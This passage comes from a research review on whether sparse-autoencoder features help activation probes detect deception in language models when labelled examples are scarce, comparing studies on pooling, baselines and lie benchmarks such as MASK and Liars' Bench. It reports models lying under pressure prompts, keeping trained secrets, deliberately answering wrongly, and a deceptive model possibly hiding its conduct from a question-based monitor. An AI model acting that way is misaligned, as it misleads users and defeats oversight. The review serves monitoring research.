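Across the 113 tasks, the average Δ showed no meaningful improvement at any of the 20 training sizes, so there was no sign that SAE features reduce the number of labels needed on average. SAE probes were selected for up to 40 tasks, so the lack of a gain can't be due to their never being used. They helped on some tasks and did harm on others. The paper plots the differences by training size with 95% confidence intervals but has no table of values, so it doesn't give an exact gain or loss for, say, ten examples. The code is available as a Python package, *sae probes*, with a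 "scarcity" setting for rerunning the experiment with another model or SAE.

To test class imbalance, the team varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps and used the same share in the test set. SAE probes were selected more often at the extremes, but again the average AUC didn't improve. This experiment tests only a mild scarcity of positives, since 5% of a 1,024-example training set would still be 51 positives, about the number at which Tyagi and Heimersheim found that extra negatives stop helping. Neither this experiment nor the one on data scarcity covers the case of five known deceptions and a thousand honest answers.

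To study label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels and tested on correct ones. The quiver test doesn't work here because wrong labels in the validation set make the choice of method unreliable, so they compared logistic regression directly with the probe using 128 features from the 16,000-feature SAE. The SAE probe had the higher AUC on many individual tasks, but its average AUC was lower and it performed poorly as the noise increased.

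### Results with plenty of labels

With up to 1,024 balanced examples, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit with this much data.

The paper also lists AUCs for last-token probes on 46 of the tasks, with an L2 dense probe next to SAE probes from two SAEs that differ in L0. A few rows show the pattern, and the bottom row gives the average of all 46:

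| Task | Dense probe | SAE probe, L0 of 68 | SAE probe, L0 of 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Common-sense answer is true | 0.695 | 0.689 | 0.708 |
| Tweet expresses sadness | 0.710 | 0.652 | 0.672 |
| Two sentences are paraphrases | 0.891 | 0.785 | 0.823 |
| Average of 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.908 | 0.919 |

The better of the two SAE probes beat the dense probe on one of the 46 tasks, tied with it to three decimal places on nine, and did worse on 36. Its AUC was lower by about 0.015 on average, and this gap grew to 0.026 with a lower L0. The dense probe's AUC was at least 0.99 on 21 tasks, which left little room for any other method to improve on it. The SAE probes fell furthest behind on the harder tasks, where there was more room for improvement.

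These losses are probably too large to be measurement noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests of SAE quality, including one built from the same 113 tasks. When Chanin reran that test on one SAE with five random seeds, the average accuracy of probes on five features had a standard deviation of only 0.002, so single runs can reliably distinguish two SAEs whose scores differ by 0.008. The test was the most reliable of the six, although it still separated variants of the same SAE design poorly. However, Chanin measured accuracy under standard conditions, and results from five training examples depend much more on which examples are used.

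The gap also appears when researchers know which concepts the data contain. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, each a sum of known directions, and tests how well probes detect whether a given direction is present. Dense logistic regression reached an average F1 score of 0.974, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. The dense probes trained on two million activations, so this result is not evidence about training with few labels. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that SAEs recovered known concepts poorly in synthetic experiments.

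The team repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, using layer 16 and an SAE from Llama Scope, a public collection for that model. SAE probes again gave no average improvement, whether the training data was plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. A few tasks did show gains with plentiful data that did not appear on Gemma. This replication is weaker evidence than the original because it used a single SAE, with 128,000 features and an L0 of only 55. On Gemma, SAEs with a low L0 had produced worse probes.

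### The advantage that disappeared

A few months before the paper, the same team had published early results from a two-week research sprint and reached the opposite conclusion. On more than 60 tasks, an SAE probe beat the best baseline in 27% of all combinations of task and training size, and in 35% of the combinations with fewer than 34 training examples. The team recommended SAE probes as a useful addition when data were scarce or some labels were wrong.

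That comparison put SAE probes at a disadvantage in one respect, because it set them against whichever baseline had the highest AUC on the test set. But a practitioner can't benefit from SAE probes winning 35% of the time without knowing when they will win. In the early results, SAE probes also had both their largest wins and their largest losses at the smallest training sizes.

In the follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team chose the method by validation AUC instead of taking the higher of the two test AUCs, as they had before. On some very noisy datasets where SAE probes had seemed to win, they couldn't reliably identify the better method, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

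The effect of taking the higher test score is easy to underestimate. Suppose that two probes are equally good on average, and that their test AUCs vary independently around the same mean with a standard deviation σ, because each depends on the training examples it happened to get. The higher of the two will on average exceed that mean by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

if the variation is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.05, which is plausible for a handful of examples, adding a second probe that is no better than the first appears to raise the AUC by 0.028. Two probes trained on the same examples vary together to some extent, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

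The early results on label noise were stronger. With 30% of labels flipped, SAE probes won on more than 40% of tasks, and at higher noise levels on more than 60%. The clearest wins were on tasks about particular phrases, where a single feature often matches the concept almost exactly, so it makes sense that wrong labels have little effect on a probe restricted to that feature. In the later paper, the average advantage under label noise also disappears, but the reason is less clear. Between the two versions, the team added tasks, switched from an SAE with a million features to one with 16,000, and replaced the L2 penalty on the SAE probe with an L1 penalty. Any of these changes could have contributed. SAE probes could also win on most tasks and still have a lower average if their losses are larger than their wins.

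### How far the result applies

An average over 113 tasks can hide a real benefit on a few of them, because Δ is zero by definition wherever a baseline is selected. If SAE probes were selected for 40 tasks and raised the AUC by 0.02 on each, the average over all tasks would rise by only 0.007. The early results suggest looking for such a benefit on tasks that a single feature can solve, where SAE probes tended to compare better with the baselines. Finding out whether deception is one of these tasks takes more labelled examples of deception than training the probe does.

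Many of the 113 tasks are also similar to one another. Besides the 21 about phrases, several groups of tasks each share a source, such as three about US states and three about time zones. Some tasks can be solved by a shortcut. On three tasks about news topics, one feature that seems to track text length has an AUC of about 0.99. A confidence interval that treats all 113 tasks as independent is therefore probably too narrow.

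One commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected to using the same layer for every task. A model might represent a concept with a few features at layer 12 but not at layer 20. A dense probe at layer 20 could still combine many weakly related directions, while an SAE probe with 16 features would fail. The commenter proposed trying each method at a range of layers. The team accepted that using a single layer somewhat favours the baselines in principle, but doubted that it made a big difference. The objection has some merit, because the team had chosen layer 20 for the baselines' performance. It matters less for their final choice of 128 features, and it would apply to a deception monitor only if its builders had no time to try several layers.

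For deception, using only the last token is a more serious limitation. In the paper's own test of pooling across tokens, SAE probes won more often, but most of those wins disappeared against a stronger dense baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from 2026, warns against attributing other studies' better results for SAE features to pooling alone. Those studies also differ in their classifiers, feature selection and baselines.

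The study used only public SAEs that other teams had trained on general text, so better SAEs might change the outcome, though so far they have changed it little. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that outperformed the available alternatives on the probing tasks in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, but was only marginally better on the 113 tasks.

None of the tasks involves strategic deception. The closest ones are to classify whether an answer to a question is true, whether a news story is fake, or whether a message is spam. In each, the model reads a text that someone else supplied, and the label describes that text. A deception monitor has to detect something about the model's own conduct, which an SAE may represent better or worse than it represents fake news. We can't tell which from an average over these tasks.

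## Do the positive results survive stronger baselines?

Three studies report that SAE probes outperform dense probes, and two of them vary the amount of labelled data. All three combine feature strengths from the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main experiments. A pooled SAE probe can use information that a last-token dense probe lacks, because the language model may not carry it forward to the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled across tokens for the dense probe too, more than half of the SAE probes' wins disappeared. They tested this with plenty of labels, so the result could differ with few.

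### Early evidence for pooled features

In October 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, reported results that they asked readers to treat as preliminary. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using activations from the middle layer of an 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one called "human". For each feature, they took either its strength on the last token or its maximum over the prompt, and they did the same for each number in the raw activation.

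With maximum pooling, SAE probes did as well as dense probes on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. On the human set, using the last token worked better than maximum pooling for the smaller model, and dense probes did slightly better on Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the SAE probe overfit the synthetic prompts because pooling made about 100 times as many features active per prompt. When more features are active, more of them match the labels by chance, which is a bigger problem when there are few labels.

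Their SAEs' training data included extra biology text, which improved the SAE probe on every set except the human one. A team could try the same for deception, but it would first need a large amount of unlabelled text in which deception is common.

Using SAE features didn't stop the probe from learning a shortcut in the labels, which the dense probe learned too. One SAE feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. Bricken and colleagues added each of three such instructions separately to 300 harmful prompts, and both probes rated almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless. The SAE feature did, however, make the shortcut easy to find.

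They also tested whether the information an SAE loses matters. Where the SAE probe did worse than the dense probe, they trained a second classifier on the SAE's reconstruction error and gave its predictions to the SAE probe as an extra input. With this input, the SAE probe matched the dense probe. Surprisingly, the classifier trained on the reconstruction error alone did about as well as the other two.

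### Summed and binarised features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, pooled differently. They added up each feature's strength over all tokens and replaced the total with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise. The result shows which features were noticeably active in the text. They trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on these values, without selecting features first. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the tasks included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic comments in five languages. For comparison, they trained a dense probe on the last token and a classifier on weighted word counts.

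The binarised features often did better than both baselines. On toxic comments, Gallifant and colleagues varied the training data from 5% to 100% of the full set. They report F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for binarised features, 0.80 to 0.85 for the dense probe, and 0.75 to 0.80 for probes on selected SAE features. The last of these is the usual SAE probe, which keeps only the features that differ most between the classes, and it did worse than the dense probe. They conclude that binarised features are robust when data is scarce. But the ranges don't show whether the lead grew as labels became scarcer, and results on 5% of a large dataset are weak evidence about training on ten examples.

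Kantamneni and colleagues also tried binarising, with the same threshold of 1, and found that it lowered performance. They binarised the maximum over tokens instead of the sum and used 128 selected features instead of all of them, so this wasn't an exact replication. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from the tasks or from how each team selected features. Neither team varied these factors one at a time.

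In an experiment closer to monitoring a model's own conduct, they predicted whether the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model would answer a factual question correctly, using activations from the question alone or from the question with a supporting passage. SAE features generally beat the last-token dense probe, and features from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted the larger model's correctness almost as well as the larger model's own features did. However, a wrong answer isn't necessarily dishonest, and this comparison again allowed pooling only for the SAE probe.

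### Performance against the number of positive examples

The most direct evidence on training with few labels comes from an OpenAI paper, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). It plots AUC against the number of positive training examples for four concepts, using activations from a version of GPT-4o.

| Concept | Texts | Positive and negative test examples |
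|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Moderation passages labelled by experts | 149 and 373 |
| Violence | The same passages | 222 and 300 |
| Hallucination | GPT-4o's answers to difficult factual questions | 1,013 and 1,017 |
| Sentiment | Film reviews | 871 and 835 |

For hallucination, they sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. No question appeared in both the training and test sets. They always trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, so the experiment tests training on little data, but not training on a few positives and thousands of negatives.

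Their SAE had 512,000 features, with 64 active on an average token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat conversations. None of this data was chosen specifically for the four concepts. The SAE probe took each feature's maximum over the text, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression. The basic dense probe used the last token.

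Tillman and Mossing chose the number of features and the penalty strengths by trying many values, and found that 1,000 features worked about best at every training size. This avoids the tied validation scores that made small-sample results in the comparison on 113 tasks hard to interpret. But anyone with only five examples of deception would have to take these settings from other concepts, which might not suit deception.

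The pooled SAE probe generally did better than the last-token dense probe on harassment, violence and hallucination. The paper shows these results only as curves, so we can't tell exactly how many labels the SAE probe saved. For harassment, as few as 10 features were competitive at the largest training set size, which suggests that a few SAE features contained most of the information the probe needed.

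On sentiment, the pooled SAE probe did worse than the last-token dense probe when labels were few. Tillman and Mossing think the model gathers most of the information about a review's sentiment at its last token, so the other tokens mainly add noise. An SAE probe restricted to the last token did better than the pooled one, which supports this explanation. Using the feature strengths from before the SAE sets most of them to zero improved the last-token SAE probe further, making it competitive with the dense probe.

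With pooling, it made no substantial difference whether the probe used feature strengths from before or after the step that makes them sparse. The SAE therefore seems to have helped by supplying good directions along which to take a maximum, and the probe didn't need sparse input to benefit from them.

### Asking the model about the concept

The method that generally needed the fewest labels in the study was prompted probing, which used no SAE. Tillman and Mossing added a yes-or-no question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, ran the model on the extended text, and trained a dense probe on the last token. With plenty of labels, this did about as well as the pooled SAE probe. Their explanation is that the question leads the model to collect relevant information from the passage at the last token. Maximum pooling collects some of the same information directly from the SAE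 features. Combining the two methods helped little.

Adding the question requires extra computation, because the model has to process the passage again in its new format. Placing the question at the end reduces this, because questions about several concepts can reuse the computation for the passage. Also naming the concept before the passage improved results only slightly.

The model's answer is also a useful baseline. Tillman and Mossing subtracted the model's score for "No" from its score for "Yes", which gives a detector that needs no labels. It did well on most concepts, although probes could beat it with enough training data. On hallucination, all the probes were much better. Putting up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt didn't improve the model's answers, and on harassment and violence more examples tended to make them worse. Tillman and Mossing may have underestimated this baseline,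 because they put little effort into wording the questions and didn't let the model reason before answering.

Tillman and Mossing raise the possibility that the question in prompted probing could lead a deceptive model to hide what it has done, particularly if the monitor and the monitored model share the same weights. They point out that a probe on activations the model has already computed can't trigger such behaviour. So it still matters whether SAE features improve an ordinary probe, even if asking a question works better on harassment. Tillman and Mossing didn't compare their probes with fine-tuning a model for the task, but they report that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat the best methods on harassment and violence.

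### New languages and formats

The benefit of pooled features was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. Tillman and Mossing ran four tests, moving from English to other languages and between single messages and multi-turn conversations, for both harassment and violence. They compared how well the methods did on the new texts when they performed equally well on the familiar ones. SAE probes generalised worse than last-token dense probes in two of the four tests, while prompted probes did at least as well as the dense probes in all four. SAE probes had trouble mainly with new languages, and the methods performed more similarly when the format changed.

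Bricken and colleagues found the opposite for languages. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, their SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the dense probe, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts. Their SAE was trained on data heavily weighted towards biology, which may have given it features for dangerous biology that work across languages. But the two studies also used different models, concepts and tests, so this may not explain the difference.

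### Why the maximum suits features but not raw activations

Taking the maximum over tokens helps SAE probes far more than dense probes because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own. Write *x* for activations and *z* for feature strengths, with *t* numbering the tokens. The two pooled probes compute

$$\text{SAE: } \; b + \sum_i w_i \max_t z_{i,t} \qquad\qquad \text{dense: } \; b + \sum_j w_j \max_t x_{j,t}$$

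If feature *i* stands for threats, its maximum over all tokens is large when a threat appears anywhere in the text. For the dense probe, the concept is a direction that involves many numbers, and the maximum of each number may come from a different token. The resulting vector may not resemble the activation of any token.

This can erase a concept. Suppose each token's activations are two numbers, and the concept is present when the first is larger than the second. One text has the activations (3, 0) and (3, 3), so the concept is present at its first token. Another text has (3, 3) at both tokens, so the concept is absent. Taking the maximum of each number gives (3, 3) for both texts, so no probe can tell them apart. A feature whose strength is the first number minus the second does distinguish them, because its maximum is 3 on the first text and 0 on the second.

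Tillman and Mossing found that maximum pooling made their dense probes worse, as this argument predicts. On the synthetic prompts of Bricken and colleagues, it seems to have helped dense probes too, so maximum pooling can preserve some information. Either way, a dense probe with maximum pooling is a weak baseline for an SAE probe. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect this is one reason Bricken and colleagues found an advantage for features. Another possible reason is that Bricken and colleagues studied only one kind of task, on which SAE probes may happen to do well.

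Averaging doesn't mix up tokens in this way, because the average of the tokens' scores equals the score of their average. But it dilutes a signal that appears on only a few tokens. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) calculates that if a fixed number of tokens carry the signal in a text of *L* tokens, the signal strength needed by a linear classifier on the average grows as √*L*. For a classifier with attention, at its best settings, it grows only as √(log *L*). Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens therefore raises the required strength tenfold for the linear classifier and by about 40% for the one with attention.

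### A dense probe that can pool

The attention-pooled probe that Kantamneni and colleagues used gives a text the score

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{s} e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The vector *v* is the direction of the concept, as in an ordinary dense probe. The vector *q* determines the tokens' weights *a*, which add up to 1. If *q* is zero, the probe averages the tokens. If *q* is a large multiple of *v*, nearly all the weight falls on the token with the highest score. The probe can therefore take a maximum along any direction, including the direction of an SAE feature, but it has to learn that direction from the labels. A pooled SAE probe with 128 features can take each feature's maximum from a different token, which this probe can't do.

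Kantamneni and colleagues first compared SAE probes with dense probes that used only the last token. SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks when they also used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used maximum pooling. The team then added attention pooling to the dense methods and, for both SAE and dense probes, used validation AUC to choose between the pooled and last-token versions. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The paper describes a random sample of 60 tasks but lists results for 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those 46. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of only five tasks, so the exact shares are uncertain.

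The individual results are more informative than the shares of wins. The SAE probe in this table uses 128 features from the SAE with an L0 of 408. The last row gives averages calculated from the paper's values for all 46 tasks.

| Task | Dense probe, last token | SAE probe, maximum | Dense probe, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
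| Person is a journalist | 0.961 | 0.875 | 0.935 |
| Two sentences are paraphrases | 0.891 | 0.777 | 0.867 |
| Average of 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

Even with maximum pooling, the SAE probe had a lower average AUC than the simple last-token probe. It beat that probe on more tasks than it did without pooling, but it did much worse on others. It did better than the attention-pooled probe on 11 tasks and worse on 25, and the two tied to three decimal places on 10.

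On hate speech, the task most like the harassment and violence that Tillman and Mossing studied, the pooled SAE probe did clearly beat the last-token dense probe. The two studies therefore agree better than their conclusions suggest. But the attention-pooled dense probe did better still on hate speech, so a dense probe could get at least as much from the other tokens without an SAE. The same may be true of harassment and violence, but Tillman and Mossing didn't include an attention-pooled dense probe. Their paper appeared two months after the one by Kantamneni and colleagues and mentions the benefits of attention pooling found there.

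A last-token probe is a poor baseline for some other monitoring tasks too. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several ways of pooling activations and found that last-token probes consistently did badly. Attention pooling worked best overall, but only slightly better than plain averaging or a simpler softmax weighting. A dense probe may therefore get much of the gain from pooling without having to learn how much weight to give each token.

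### Attention pooling when labels are few

Kantamneni and colleagues tested attention pooling under their standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples. With only ten, an attention-pooled probe could be a much weaker baseline. On Gemma-2-9B, its two vectors, *q* and *v*, have 7,168 weights in total, twice as many as an ordinary dense probe. Each label also applies to the whole text and doesn't show which token matters, so both the choice of token and the signal to detect must be learned from the same few labels. Maximum pooling of SAE features needs no labels to choose the token, because it takes each feature's value where that feature is strongest. If SAE features do reduce the number of labels needed, it is plausible that they do so on long texts where the signal is brief.

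There is some evidence that attention pooling performs poorly in such conditions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict the label that a safety classifier gives to a model's answer. When the classes were unbalanced, attention pooling did consistently worse than a linear probe on activations averaged over tokens, often by a wide margin. The paper's explanation is that positive examples were too rare for the probe to learn which tokens to attend to. Balancing the classes helped considerably, but attention pooling still did worse than averaging. These probes used a transformed version of the activations, so the size of the effect may differ for ordinary activations.

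A fair test with few labels would therefore include both dense probes that average over tokens and attention probes, which learn how to weight them. Otherwise an SAE probe might score higher only because the attention probe had too few examples to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim come closest to such a test. They trained pooled SAE probes, averaged dense probes and attention probes on 1 to 150 positive examples of spam and of dishonest answers.

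## Do SAE features help to detect deception itself?

No published study seems to show that SAE features help when labels are few. Tyagi and Heimersheim appear to be the only researchers to have varied the number of deception examples for both dense probes and SAE probes, and they don't state in the text of their paper which did better. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared the two on four kinds of lie in *Beyond Liars' Bench* and found little difference, but they trained on 1,000 examples. Both studies depend on deception labels, which are harder to get right than labels for spam or hate speech, and a wrong label does more damage when there are few labels.

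### What a deception label requires

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept the statement as true.

MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Ren and colleagues label a model's response in four steps:

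1. Give the model a pressure prompt, a scenario in which honesty conflicts with some other objective.
2. Ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For a yes-or-no proposition, add two indirect questions.
3. Have a language model work out which answer each response implies.
4. Compare the answers with a program. The response is a lie if it contradicts a belief that the model stated consistently in the neutral answers.

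A response doesn't count as a lie if it avoids the question or if the neutral answers on its topic disagree with each other. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the six kinds of scenario has no belief prompts because the system prompt supplies the facts.

The definition includes intent, but the procedure doesn't check for it. Ren and colleagues tried to build intent into the scenarios by choosing situations, such as a press statement, in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone. They also avoided obvious fiction and claims of new evidence that might change the model's belief.

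The automated labels agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. A probe trained on thousands of examples can tolerate some wrong labels, but the risk is larger with only five positives. If each label had an independent 13.6% chance of being wrong, all five would be right only 48% of the time. A team could check all five by hand, but that would correct only mistakes in the automated labels and would not show what the model believed or intended.

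Smith and colleagues use MASK to show that those doubts are serious. In one scenario, the system prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House after an incident there that nobody else knows about. The president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. Under MASK's rules, this is a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation, and an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to fool the reader. They also asked several models how likely such system prompts were in real use, and all but one rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

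A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. With MASK's prompts, one request to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. A labeller who compared Gemini's answers with and without the prompt would record the claim as a lie, even though Gemini may have believed it.

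Smith and colleagues' remaining concern is how to tell strategic deception from a trained reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably producing a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything. They expect simple kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms inside the model, which would make it more likely that a few labels pick out features for only one kind.

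### Training on a handful of dishonest answers

Lies are common in MASK. Ten models that Ren and colleagues tested, all from early 2025 or earlier, lied on 27% to 63% of the examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore had to withhold dishonest answers from training to make them scarce. They used activations from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in neutral conditions, so that a false answer under pressure could not be due to ignorance.

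They compared 13 probes. Three types (dense logistic regression, an SAE probe and a cosine similarity probe) each came in four versions with different pooling, and the thirteenth was an attention probe. The cosine similarity probe learns no weights. It scores a pooled activation *x* by

$$\cos(x, \bar{a}^{+}) - \cos(x, \bar{a}^{-})$$

where the two barred vectors are the average activations of the positive and negative training examples. With one positive example, the probe simply asks whether a new answer resembles that example more than it resembles the average honest answer.

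In the main experiments, Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the settings of every probe in advance. This leaves more positive examples for training and avoids tied validation scores. But they gave the dense probe's L2 penalty and the SAE probe's L1 penalty the same value, which may suit one probe better than the other because activations and feature strengths have different scales. They also report results with penalties tuned on a separate pool of labels.

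Adding extra honest answers raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.055 when there were few positives. These answers may be especially useful negatives because they come from the same scenarios as the dishonest ones. A feature for press releases or sales talk is active on both, so the probe learns to ignore it.

Recall at a false-positive rate of 1% rose less on MASK (by 0.034) than on spam (by 0.093). With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC on MASK shrank to 0.007 while the gain in recall was 0.041, so extra honest answers may remain useful for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. The recall figures are rough, though. If each of the 1,000 public examples supplies one answer, training on 340 honest and 150 dishonest answers would leave at most about 250 honest ones for a balanced test set. Two or three of those would determine the 1% threshold in each run, although averaging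 over ten random splits helps.

These numbers measure the effect of extra negatives, averaged over the five best of 13 probes, so we can't tell from them whether SAE features reduced the number of labels needed. The paper gives the scores of individual probes only in plots, and its text doesn't rank dense and SAE probes on MASK. Tyagi and Heimersheim have published their code, so another team could produce a table of AUCs by probe and number of positives without designing a new experiment.

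Such a table would still cover only one SAE for the Llama model, with an L0 of 121. On spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried a second SAE, with 262,000 features and an L0 of 259, which did worse than the one with an L0 of 408. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs with a higher L0 tended to do better, so one might do better on MASK too.

### Generated examples

When there are few positive examples, a language model can also write more of them. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this on spam, not on MASK. They gave GPT-4o mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails and asked for new ones that differed in structure. Doubling the number of positives with these synthetic emails raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.026 and their recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails did.

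More generated emails did not always help. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, average performance fell, particularly when there were very few real emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to overfit to the generator's style. They read the generated emails and found that some were highly similar.

Cosine similarity probes got much worse with many generated emails, and dense probes improved moderately before levelling off, but SAE probes kept improving even at 10 and 20 times the original number of emails. This may be because averaging a real email with 19 variants makes features peculiar to that email stand out less during feature selection. However, a probe can also gain more because it started from a lower score, so this result doesn't show that SAE probes needed fewer real emails.

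Generating lies is harder than generating spam because a lie has to contradict what the monitored model believes, while a spam email is spam whoever wrote it. If another model writes the false answer, the monitored model's activations show how it reads a falsehood, which may differ from how it produces one. A team could instead generate new pressure prompts, run the monitored model on each, and check its belief separately, but this yields a positive example only when the model lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim add that if only a misaligned system could produce new examples of its own misalignment, people could not easily verify them.

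The number of labels needed may also fall as models grow. In the spam experiments on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples, although the trend was uneven. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't test whether this holds for dishonesty.

### Dense and SAE probes on four kinds of lie

Moustafa and colleagues trained the same types of probe either on activations from layer 31 of 46 in Gemma-2-27B or on the 131,072 features that a Gemma Scope SAE computes from those activations. They used the same 1,000 training examples for both inputs, taken from DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 fabrications, omissions and exaggerations.

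They tested the probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues. In Convincing Game, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something untrue about itself, for example that it is human. In Gender Secret, a model trained to know the user's gender and keep it secret denies knowing it. In the two Harm Pressure sets, which involve dangerous knowledge, the model either picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that it can answer correctly or denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

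The table gives AUCs for logistic regression. For the two columns on the right, Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on half of each test set and evaluated it on the other half. These probes used either the activations or the SAE features at the end of a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, with the answer "No" already filled in.

| Kind of lie | Dense, trained on DolusChat | SAE, trained on DolusChat | Dense, trained on the same kind | SAE, trained on the same kind |
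|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender Secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm Pressure, wrong choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm Pressure, denial of knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Moustafa and colleagues compared the representations at only one training size, so their results don't show the effect of label scarcity. Two methods that perform equally well with 1,000 examples can perform very differently with ten.

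The columns for DolusChat provide little evidence even about the representation, because only the probes for Convincing Game performed clearly above chance. Two probes that both score 0.48, for example, have learned nothing useful about that kind of lie. In the bottom row, an AUC of 0.31 means that the probe tends to rank honest answers above deceptive ones, so reversing its scores would give 0.69. The SAE probe's AUC is further from 0.5 than the dense probe's, and by that measure it carries slightly more information. But nobody could know to reverse the scores without labelled examples of this kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so differences of 0.04 or 0.05 may be noise.

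The columns on the right are more informative. When the training and test examples contained the same kind of lie, the AUC averaged 0.77 for both SAE features and activations. Gemma Scope's features therefore seem to preserve nearly all the information about these lies that a linear probe can extract from the activations, without making it easier to use. The features could still have an advantage at ten labels, but this result isn't evidence of one.

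The SAE probes in this study also differed from the usual ones in giving a weight to all 131,072 features, since the paper describes neither feature selection nor an L1 penalty. The hoped-for advantage of SAE features depends on solutions that use few of them, and nothing in this training procedure favoured such solutions. The largest gain for SAE features came from a simpler classifier, which uses the difference between the two class averages as its direction. On Convincing Game, its AUC was 0.63 with features and 0.53 with activations, but logistic regression did better than that with either.

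Some of the answers labelled deceptive may not be attempts to deceive. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of the Harm Pressure questions, in which the user says that a correct answer will help to make a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model that meant to deceive would be unlikely to do. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed, and other models may behave differently. Still, if the set mixes deception with a clumsy form of refusal, that may be one reason why even probes trained on the same kind of wrong choice reached only 0.61.

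### How dense deception probes get their labels

Researchers who train dense deception probes often avoid scarcity by having the model lie on request. The instruction then supplies the label. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), and von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, later tested three of their designs along with five others:

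- *Instructed pairs* place the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest.
- *Role-play* uses scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.
- *Self-description* uses a single pair of examples, the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

The test set has 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions either as ordinary assistants or as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Von Klinski and colleagues count a persona's false answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an assistant. Smith and colleagues would call many of these answers role-play rather than lies.

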